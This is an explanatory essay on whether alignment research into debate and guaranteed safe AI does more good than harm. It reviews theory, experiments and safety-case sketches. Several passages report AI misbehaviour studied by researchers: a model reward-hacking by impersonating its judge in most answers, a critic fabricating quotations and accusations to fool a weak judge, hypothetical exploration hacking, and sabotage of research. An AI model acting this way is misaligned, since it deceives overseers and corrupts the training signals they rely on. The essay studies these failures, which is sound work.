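# Whether research into specific recipes for safe AI does more good than harm

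## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of it aims to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. A large class of this research proposes specific methods of building safe AI. Some people in the field think these proposals could leave the world in more danger than it would face without them.

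Writers define loss of control in different ways. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, treats it as a hypothetical malfunction. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarizes the report's scenario as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with control costly or impossible to regain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that could lead to this. Computer Weekly reported that the experts judged systems not yet capable of causing loss of control, and that the evidence did not show when or how they might become so. Unlike an ordinary accident, loss of control may be irreversible. At the top level of the severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI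 Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work.

### Two reasons to do alignment research

Recipe research proposes a specific method for building safe AI systems. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that a person could supervise an AI this way on questions too hard for the person to check alone. Methods with this purpose are called scalable oversight. Problem-finding research is valuable mainly because it discovers or clarifies unsolved problems. For instance, researchers may deliberately train a model to have a flaw such as deceptiveness, then study how the flaw arises and whether current safety methods catch it. They call such models "model organisms of misalignment", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

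Each kind of work has a theory of change, the chain of steps by which it is supposed to improve the outcome. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives one for pragmatic interpretability, the use of lightweight tools for looking inside a model: researchers apply their skills to concrete problems, this quickly yields tools for monitoring and control, and the tools help with real safety issues such as detecting hidden goals. For recipe research in general, the chain is that researchers find a method, developers adopt it, and the systems they build fail less often or less badly. For problem-finding research, the chain is that researchers show that something is unsolved, and then either other researchers work on it or the people who make decisions about AI become more careful. Both chains depend on other people acting on the research.

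A similar division appears in how institutions sort the field. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment, including loss of control, in one chapter and the development of trustworthy systems, from specification through design to verification, in another. But these chapters group work by subject, and the same project can serve either theory of change. Somebody may try to write a formal specification of safe behaviour because they hope to build a system that meets it, or because they expect the attempt to fail in an instructive way. Much of the dispute described below depends on that possibility.

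### The exchange of July 2024

On 8 July 2024, a team at Google DeepMind posted a summary of its new paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. In the paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models in every role, using weaker models in place of human judges. Judges did better with debate than when a single AI argued for an answer it had been told to defend. The results were mixed when compared with judges who answered the question themselves, and the team called the overall results "weakly promising".

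Joe Collman, a regular commenter on the forum, asked for the argument that research of this kind makes anyone safer in expectation. He could see two ways it might. Debate might be an oversight method that keeps working up to superintelligence. Or it might be an interim safeguard that lets people use fairly capable AIs for alignment research without unacceptable risk, or that shows them early that they cannot. He expected debate research to make things worse on both counts. It seemed to him that before the research produced an approach that works, it would likely produce one that many people believe in and that fails catastrophically. One has to weigh the failures the method removes against the risks people take only because they trust it. He held back from detailed comments on the paper because, he wrote, improving it would at best leave fewer red flags.

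Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, accepted both hopes as reasonable but amended the more ambitious one. He usually thought of debate as having to last until AIs make human researchers obsolete, a lower bar than superintelligence, though he found it plausible that such schemes would go further if powerful AIs eventually took over the judge's role. His main reply was that Collman's argument would count equally against all alignment work. If some fatal failure will always remain, then fixing any other failure only makes people less afraid, and one should fix nothing. Shah said this follows only if catastrophe is certain. If it is merely possible, removing some of the ways it can happen lowers its probability. The work could still do net harm if people respond by taking more risks, but he thought anyone who believes that should give a specific argument, because the presumption against it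 should be strong.

Shah then asked for an example of alignment work that Collman did consider net positive, where the theory of change is that the work provides a better way to build powerful AI. Collman wanted to change the wording to a better *process* for building it, to avoid presuming a concrete method before anyone has looked hard at the problem. Shah rejected the change because he thought it introduced a separate argument, that the field should move to some other way of working in the hope of stronger safety measures later.

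### The work Collman favours

Collman did give a list, with guaranteed safe AI at the top. This is a family of proposals that combine a model of the world, a safety specification (a formal statement of which effects on the world are acceptable) and a verifier that checks an AI against the specification. He thought the names "guaranteed safe" and "provably safe" were silly overstatements. He was keenest on the specification, because he expected work on it to show how hard the problem is and how far anyone is from solving it.

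Collman next listed the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for methods that hold up under worst-case assumptions. He liked it because it seemed likely to uncover new problems, and because a result might be general enough to come closer to a fundamental fix than to a patch for some behaviour that people had noticed and disliked. He also named the model organisms built by Evan Hubinger and his collaborators, but worried that researchers might target and fix a concrete problem while its underlying cause went on producing problems that nobody had found. He ended with a group of foundational programmes: singular learning theory (a mathematical account of what neural networks learn and why), the study of natural abstractions (concepts that very different minds might all arrive at), agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) and, with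 two question marks, computational mechanics (the study of the structure a system needs in order to predict its surroundings).

As far as Shah could tell, Collman valued nearly everything on the list for discovering or clarifying problems, and so for showing that no solution exists yet. This held even for guaranteed safe AI and ARC's theory, which on their face are attempts to build something. So he concluded that they really disagreed about whether research that offers "a specific recipe" for safe AI, as people now do it, does more harm than good, as Collman believed, or more good than harm, as Shah did.

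Collman found this description confusing, and he had a point. Debate, guaranteed safe AI and ARC's theory all involve identifying problems and solving them where possible, which either contributes to building safe systems or provides evidence that a solution is missing. In his view, the approaches differ in how fundamental the problems they uncover are. He expected guaranteed safe AI and ARC's theory to run into deep problems that researchers would probably not solve in practice, and that would therefore serve as a warning. He expected scalable oversight on its own to reveal fewer and shallower problems, which people would fix, producing systems that look plausibly safe but are not. He conceded that worst-case assumptions can be too conservative, but thought them the principled choice given how little people currently understand AI.

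This is a better statement of the dispute than Shah's, I'd be tempted to say, but it is also harder to act on.

Nobody can measure in advance how fundamental the problems that a line of research uncovers will be. Shah also saw a tension in the ranking, because debate can serve as a specification within guaranteed safe AI. That framework treats its specification as infallible, so it seemed to him less likely to expose debate's flaws. Collman answered that he was interested only in the most demanding kinds of specification.

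### How far the disagreement goes

Collman asked safety researchers to give much more weight to people's reactions when they choose what to work on, but said he was not against safety work. He guessed that debate research does more harm than good where loss of control is concerned, and said several times that he might be wrong. He expected debate to help with moderate disasters, such as those that follow from misuse. He would have been less worried if only researchers as cautious as Shah were going to use the results. If he had expected the world to have 25 years to get things right, he would have been keen on most hands-on technical approaches, including debate.

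In a later comment, however, Collman guessed that most technical safety work is net negative in expectation, and asked the people doing it to make a clearer case for it. That claim is much broader than one about debate, and it lends some support to Shah's suspicion that the argument applies to nearly everything.

Shah ended the 2024 discussion convinced that he had identified the crux in his first reply. Collman believed that a realistic amount of work on current agendas in the time available would still leave some fatal failures, so going ahead would very probably end in catastrophe unless countries coordinated impressively well. Shah did not believe this, but he agreed that anyone who did should regard much technical work, including work on debate, as net negative because it weakens the will to coordinate.

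Pessimism may not fully explain the disagreement, though. In December 2025 Shah had a similar argument with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Ngo put the chance of doom below one half, yet he could not tell whether RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly) was good, bad or neutral overall. Only work aimed at a principled understanding seemed robustly positive to him. Shah found this combination of views strange, because if the outcome is really so uncertain, many ordinary improvements ought to shift it towards a good one. Ngo doubted whether anyone can tell which changes are improvements, and a person can doubt that without expecting catastrophe.

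### What "net positive" compares

A piece of research is net positive if it makes catastrophe less likely than it would have been without the research, and net negative if it makes catastrophe more likely. All its effects count, including changes in what companies and governments do, so a method can pass every technical test and still be net negative. The comparison is between expected risks, so a single bad result does not settle it. Shah granted to Ngo that the work he defends could turn out to be harmful, and claimed only that in aggregate it substantially lowers expected risk.

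The answer also depends on the baseline, because "without the work" can mean that the researchers do nothing or that they spend the same years on something else. Debate research could easily be better than doing nothing but worse than that other work. Shah's formulation uses the first baseline, whereas Collman's advice about choosing research directions often uses the second.

Three weeks before the exchange, Critch (2024) argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that whether any field of technical research helps humanity depends on who receives the results and what they do with them. Collman cited the essay in support of his position. Shah replied that it shows only that safety work *can* be net negative, which he had never denied, and that Critch had carefully avoided arguing for or against any particular work. To show that particular work is net negative, a critic needs to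 identify a mechanism and give some idea of its size.

Critics have proposed several ways this research could do harm. One is risk compensation, in which a safety measure lowers decision-makers' perceived risk (the probability they assign to catastrophe), so they take more risk. This does harm if their new choices add more to the actual risk than the measure removed. Another is commercial usefulness, which can lead to harm without any false belief about safety. David Krueger, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, describes a "ditch of danger" in which systems are aligned well enough to be worth a great deal of money but not well enough to be trustworthy.

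Another mechanism depends on whether company leaders and policymakers can recognise a safety problem. Problems they can recognise are legible, and the rest are illegible. If leaders will not deploy an AI while a legible problem is unsolved (the halt assumption), then solving the legible problems removes their reason to wait, even though the illegible ones remain unsolved.

Finally, a weak safety measure may reduce the will to adopt a stronger one. This is crowding out, which Shah called opportunity cost. It caused some confusion in 2024 because Collman had been counting it as risk compensation, reasoning that failing to push for stronger measures is itself risky. Shah treated the two as separate, and thought the link from lower perceived risk to weaker measures was very weak.

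## Debate between AI systems as a route to safe AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and this recipe set off the 2024 exchange. RLHF depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. Someone reading a long scientific analysis may miss a subtle flaw, so a second AI that points out flaws would help. But that AI could invent flaws, and the reader would then need help judging its criticism too. In a debate, two AIs keep answering each other's criticisms until the dispute comes down to something the reader can settle.

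### How a debate works

The trainer asks two AIs, often copies of one model, the same question. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which side gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one AI's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to persuade the judge and expose the other's mistakes. After training, a developer can skip the debates and use only the opening answers.

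Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,000, and the judge has time to test only one number. The right answer is 168, but Alice says 169. To defend this, she has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says 95 below 500, which is right, and 74 above, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into 37 primes between 500 and 750 and 37 between 750 and 1,000, and Bob challenges the last figure, which should be 36. After about ten splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 871 is prime. The judge divides 871 by 13, gets 67, and declares Bob the winner.

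The judge has only added pairs of numbers and tested one number. If Alice had said 168, Bob would have had no false figure to attack, so her best policy is to tell the truth from the start. A full justification of the answer would cover every number below 1,000. The debate follows a single path through it, which is informative because Bob chose that path while trying to win.

### What the theory promises

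Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require, to work out how far this can stretch a judge's abilities. They replaced the person with a simple algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class known as P. If an AI offers a solution and H only has to check it, H can deal with NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. With two debaters, the answer to a question q is "yes" when

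∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies at each turn, she can respond in a way that leads the judge to side with her. Each extra round lets debate settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game of limited length, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

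The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move. Such debaters can always find the false step in a lie. Real ones might not, so the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues state as their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ from one setting to another, and they describe the complexity results as analogies only. If the claim holds, they hope that training will reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither AI can do better by changing its own strategy, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In their one experiment, which was very simple, two agents chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a classifier. When the classifier could see only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

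Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with part of the computing problem. Under the original rules, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. Under the paper's protocols, a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who can run exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. The debaters therefore give up the zooming in that kept the debate about primes short.

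Debate also requires the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and proves that very little inspection can be enough, even for complex problems.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate researchers found the method's best-known flaw themselves. In the example about counting primes, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half. Had he known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to attack. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, described how a dishonest debater can put an honest one in that position. Alice takes an easy question and breaks her false answer into subclaims that are extremely hard to check. Bob can tell that at least one of them must be false, but finding it would take more computation than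 he has. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. Under the older rules, a debater who cannot identify a flaw does not win, so the false answer stands. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

Their remedy makes Alice find the flaw instead of Bob. Alice, now the "prover", gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the "estimator", says how probable he thinks each subclaim is, without having to pick out the false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a claim that a person can judge. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps Alice, because Bob gives the unclear subclaims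 low probabilities and she cannot show that any of his estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers.

This makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, since Bob can also give low probabilities to subclaims that are true. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and Bob puts each at 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%, although none of his estimates looks unreasonable. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore requires a stability condition that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not have large effects on the conclusion. In the software case, Alice would need enough tests that her argument survives doubts about any one of them. She needs only one stable way of breaking down the argument to win.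 If none exists, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true, which makes debate less useful but does not let false answers through.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the six current authors, found and fixed the mistake. The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim taken by itself.

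### Experiments with untrained debaters

In early experiments, human judges answered questions about a story of several thousand words that they could not see, while debaters could read the story and quote from it. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one-turn and two-turn debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Consultancy represents the worst case of RLHF, in which the person giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Judges were more accurate with debate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, as Michael recounts in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human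 debaters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues recovered it with language models and better prompts, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

In all of this work, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. A judge who has not read a story will learn something from two debaters quoting it, but this is little evidence of how debate would help a judge who sees everything but reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues designed their 2024 study to fill this gap. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and reduced every question to a choice between two answers. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the article. Five tasks had no hidden article and covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth combined images with text. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides for three rounds. The judges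 were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but the team acknowledged that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers the question without help is a tougher comparison. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but all of them did better still when they could read the article. On the five tasks with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. The team gave these two less weight because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters.

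The study's most encouraging result came when an AI could choose which answer to defend. When it chose the wrong one, judges noticed far more often if an opponent argued against it than if it argued alone as a consultant. With an opponent, judges were also slightly worse at accepting right answers. This is probably worthwhile for training, since a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the AI to give more of them.

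The main limitation is that the team prompted existing models to debate, whereas the theory is about debaters that have learned to win. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever side had to lie. As a rough substitute for training the debaters, the team picked the most persuasive of four draft statements, but this did not make judges more accurate. Neither did holding three rounds instead of one. The team considered both results mildly negative signs.

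Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an untrained critic helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged. On three pairs, debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. On the other two, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

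They also found that a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit and that later rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the PSPACE theorem, debate gets its power from long exchanges. The experiment is therefore evidence that critics are useful, but it provides little evidence about the step-by-step breakdown that the theory describes.

People may be better judges of debates than weak AIs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. By design, about half the participants started out with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The improvement from debate was significant, but guessing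 would have given 50%. Panels with weighted votes did best, at 65.3%. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related claims that nobody had debated, but the data do not support this (p = 1.0).

AI judges in the same study showed no clear pattern. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Using a panel of AI judges did not significantly help.

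### Experiments with trained debaters

Training could improve debate by teaching the AIs to find real flaws, or worsen it by teaching them to fool the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to win debates against itself on the reading task, and AI judges answered more accurately as a result. Training consultants to persuade brought no such gain. But here too the judges could not see the text.

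Google DeepMind has since run a larger test without that advantage, with Shah again a co-author. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human rater. The judge here was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, Bob then wrote a critique and earned the share of the judge's votes that Alice did not get. The researchers used an answer key only for monitoring.

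Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, a pattern that researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, she was inserting remarks that posed as comments by the judge or a critic about 90% of the time. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key. The steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak because most tasks that call for scalable oversight have no answer key, so a developer cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

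Debate worked this well only after the team limited the length of Bob's critiques. In trial runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. The team now thinks that debaters will hack the judge unless the rules prevent it. Limits of up to 150 words did prevent it, but they also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, which is some evidence that extra rounds can help after all, although her replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

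Other training experiments from 2026 had less favourable results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems and found that the AI's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly persuaded the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts, and found that critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

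Debate at first only sometimes helped a judge, but with careful rules it can now keep AI systems honest for longer during training on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether this carries over to subjects where nobody can look up the answer. Persuasive nonsense may be much harder to spot in those subjects.

### From debate to safe AI

Even if it does carry over, developers still need a plan for using debate. Under Shah's plan, they would use it to train AIs that help with research, including alignment research, while people can still follow enough of the argument to judge it. Once such AIs had replaced human researchers, trusted AI systems could take over as judges of still more powerful ones. The DeepMind experiment imitates a similar plan, in which each generation of models judges the training of the next.

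In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied such chains, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the trusted overseer. They measured the gap between the two in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead makes a player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. At a 400-point gap, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games they tried, which included catching hidden flaws in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from a model fitted to games and are weak evidence about any real system, but it would be unwise to entrust civilisation to a method that fails about half the time. Developers would have to keep the gap between generations small. The unreliable AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues are a problem for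 the same stage of the plan.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael rejects the argument that debate would solve alignment by producing truthful AIs that we could ask what to do. People may not say what they actually want, and what they want now may differ from what they would want on reflection. A third-party judge has no access to what they actually want or would want on reflection, so debate cannot supply a training signal for either. This is less of an obstacle if the AIs only do research, because many research questions do not depend on anybody's values.

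### The premises that remain unproved

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate in this way. All four authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this case, a system slightly better than people does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. One copy of the system discusses ideas with the staff but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper, and the operators reset the data centre.

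The developer has to show that training has brought the system close to the best possible play. But an AI could keep a certain counterargument from people by never trying it, so that training never rewards it. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule it out, though they offer several ideas. One is to keep training Bob while Alice is held fixed. If her reward hardly drops, that is evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

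The sketch then requires that debaters who play well are honest in all but a small fraction of cases. This depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and on judges whose verdicts reliably favour correct answers. For the protocol, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished and whose main theorem later needed correcting. They noted that it would help little if many of the relevant questions had no stable argument. The DeepMind results show how readily a trained critic can exploit a weak judge. Human judges have weaknesses too, and Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

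The system also has to stay honest once it is in use. The plan is to keep training it to correct any drift towards dishonesty before it goes far. This works only if a few bad decisions cannot do much damage, which the developer has to show. Buhl and colleagues think this is plausible for an isolated system in a data centre that the operators keep resetting. It is less obvious for alignment research than for routine engineering, because a company could build its next model on a single false result.

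Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet make a strong argument along these lines, but they thought gradual progress was possible and worthwhile. Other researchers object more generally to how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that in established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment.

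### Whether debate will seem to work first

Collman predicted that research on debate would produce something many people believe in before it produced something that works. The DeepMind study contains a small example of what worried him. When the researchers instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge, Bob kept fabricating errors throughout training and the judge believed them. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob, so anyone who looked only at her accuracy would have thought the debates were going well. The researchers knew otherwise because they had an answer key and read the transcripts. The word limit also fits Collman's worry, because it fixes a weakness that they happened to notice.

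In the baseline, the AI impersonated its judge in nearly every answer, which is an obvious warning sign. Debate stopped this, but less noticeable failures remained, with Alice still taking shortcuts and Bob still quibbling about the wording of problems. Accuracy was also higher with debate and held up for longer, so debate removed real failures as well as the impersonation. If companies train their models with AI judges anyway, which seems likely, a judge that hears a critic is safer than one that does not. The prediction would come true only if the remaining failures were serious enough, and the improvement convincing enough, to tempt people into uses they would otherwise have avoided.

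So far, the researchers have not oversold debate. They published the obfuscation problem, the mistaken theorem and the judge hacking themselves. Company managers who read their work may be less careful, and none of these experiments involved them. An experiment could still test the technical half of Collman's prediction. Researchers would train debaters on questions that the judge cannot check but a separate group of experts can, and withhold the experts' answers until the judge's verdicts looked reliable. If the experts then found that most of the verdicts were wrong, the experiment would provide an example of the failure Collman predicted.

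## Guaranteed safe AI and ARC's worst-case theory

Debate relies on the decision of a judge, who can be fooled. The two programmes at the top of Collman's list set a higher standard. Guaranteed safe AI would replace the judge's verdict with a mathematical proof or a calculated limit on the risk. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) abandons a method as soon as somebody can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Collman favoured both because he expected them to uncover deeper problems.

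### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several existing proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers. The authors object that current tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

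Their alternative has three components. The world model takes an AI's proposed action and what people know about the current situation, and returns what could happen next. It attaches probabilities where it can. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it returns only the set of possible outcomes.

The safety specification defines which of those predicted consequences are acceptable. It has to use the world model's terms, so a rule about temperature requires a model that includes temperature. It may forbid an outcome altogether or limit its probability.

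The verifier tries to show that the AI's proposal is acceptable, given the world model and the specification. Ideally it produces a proof. Failing that, it may produce an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that would approach a correct bound given enough computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and think only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Ordinary tests rank near the bottom, and a proof short enough for a person to read and check ranks at the top.

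If the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the system will violate the specification with at most the stated probability. This guarantee does not cover harms missing from the specification or events missing from the model. But it holds however the AI was built and whatever its goals are, because the verifier can check each proposal without looking inside the system that made it.

### A guarantee for a chemical reactor

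Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a chemical reactor and tries to save electricity. The specification requires that the temperature never exceed 90°C. According to the world model, the reaction adds between 0 and 3 degrees each minute, and the cooling system removes as many degrees as the AI requests, up to 5. The model gives only a range for the heat, without probabilities.

Each minute the AI proposes an amount of cooling, c. If the temperature is now T, it can be at most T + 3 − c a minute later. The verifier approves the proposal if

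T + 3 − c ≤ 90

and otherwise hands over to a simple backup that runs the cooling at full power. At 85 degrees, the AI can propose no cooling at all, because the reactor will reach 88 at most. If it proposes the same at 88 degrees, the reactor could reach 91, so the verifier refuses and the backup brings the temperature down to 86 or lower. Every approved proposal leaves the reactor at 90 degrees or below, and every refusal cools it by at least 2 degrees. A reactor that starts at or below 90 therefore stays there for as long as the model is right. The AI could be trying to blow up the plant and the proof would still hold.

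*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, describes a kind of architecture that engineers already use. An advanced controller stays in charge only while a more cautious one could still recover the system. The advantage is that the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead.

The weak point is that the guarantee depends on the model being right. The pump may corrode, or an impurity may make the reaction hotter than anyone thought possible. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee is about 99.86% for a day but only about 59% for a year. These are minimum probabilities, so the actual risk may be much smaller, but the proof cannot show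 that it is. A monitor that compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions would help, unless the cooling itself has failed.

### Where the method stops extending to general AI

If the system gave people advice instead of controlling a reactor, the specification might be that it never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example themselves and point out how much it would demand. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute may track harm well enough in ordinary use but fail once a powerful system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

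The world model also becomes a problem, because it now has to include people. A model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be a general AI, as the paper acknowledges, and probably one that nobody could inspect. The paper suggests treating people as the reactor model treats heat, by listing everything they might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. For the reactor, that caution means generating somewhat less electricity. For an adviser, it could mean that the verifier rejects nearly everything, since somebody might misunderstand or misuse almost any advice.

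The paper's list of possible applications has the same problem. One is translating programs from C into Rust, where the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. Another is an AI that designs climate interventions, where the specification is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. A programmer could start formalising the specification for the translated code, but the one for the climate is still only a description of what people hope for.

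Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, then sufficiently good models must exist. This is true, but the useful model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people cannot read. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires people to write the assumptions down.

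### The scale of specifications

The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of people judges safety by intuition and preference |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states |
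| 5 | Formal rules that an AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The reactor's temperature limit is a level 3 specification. Shah placed debate at level 2 because the rule would be written in ordinary language and AI systems would argue about what it implies.

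He was right that a verifier cannot catch a flaw in its own specification, whether the specification is debate or a temperature limit. If the reactor's engineers mistakenly set the limit at 90 degrees and the vessel bursts at 80, every proof will still pass verification. But the people writing a specification can question it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several specifications at once, having AI systems look for cases where two candidates disagree, and publishing the result so that outsiders can challenge it. These measures depend on somebody noticing the mistake, much as a safe outcome from debate depends on somebody noticing how the debaters have fooled the judge.

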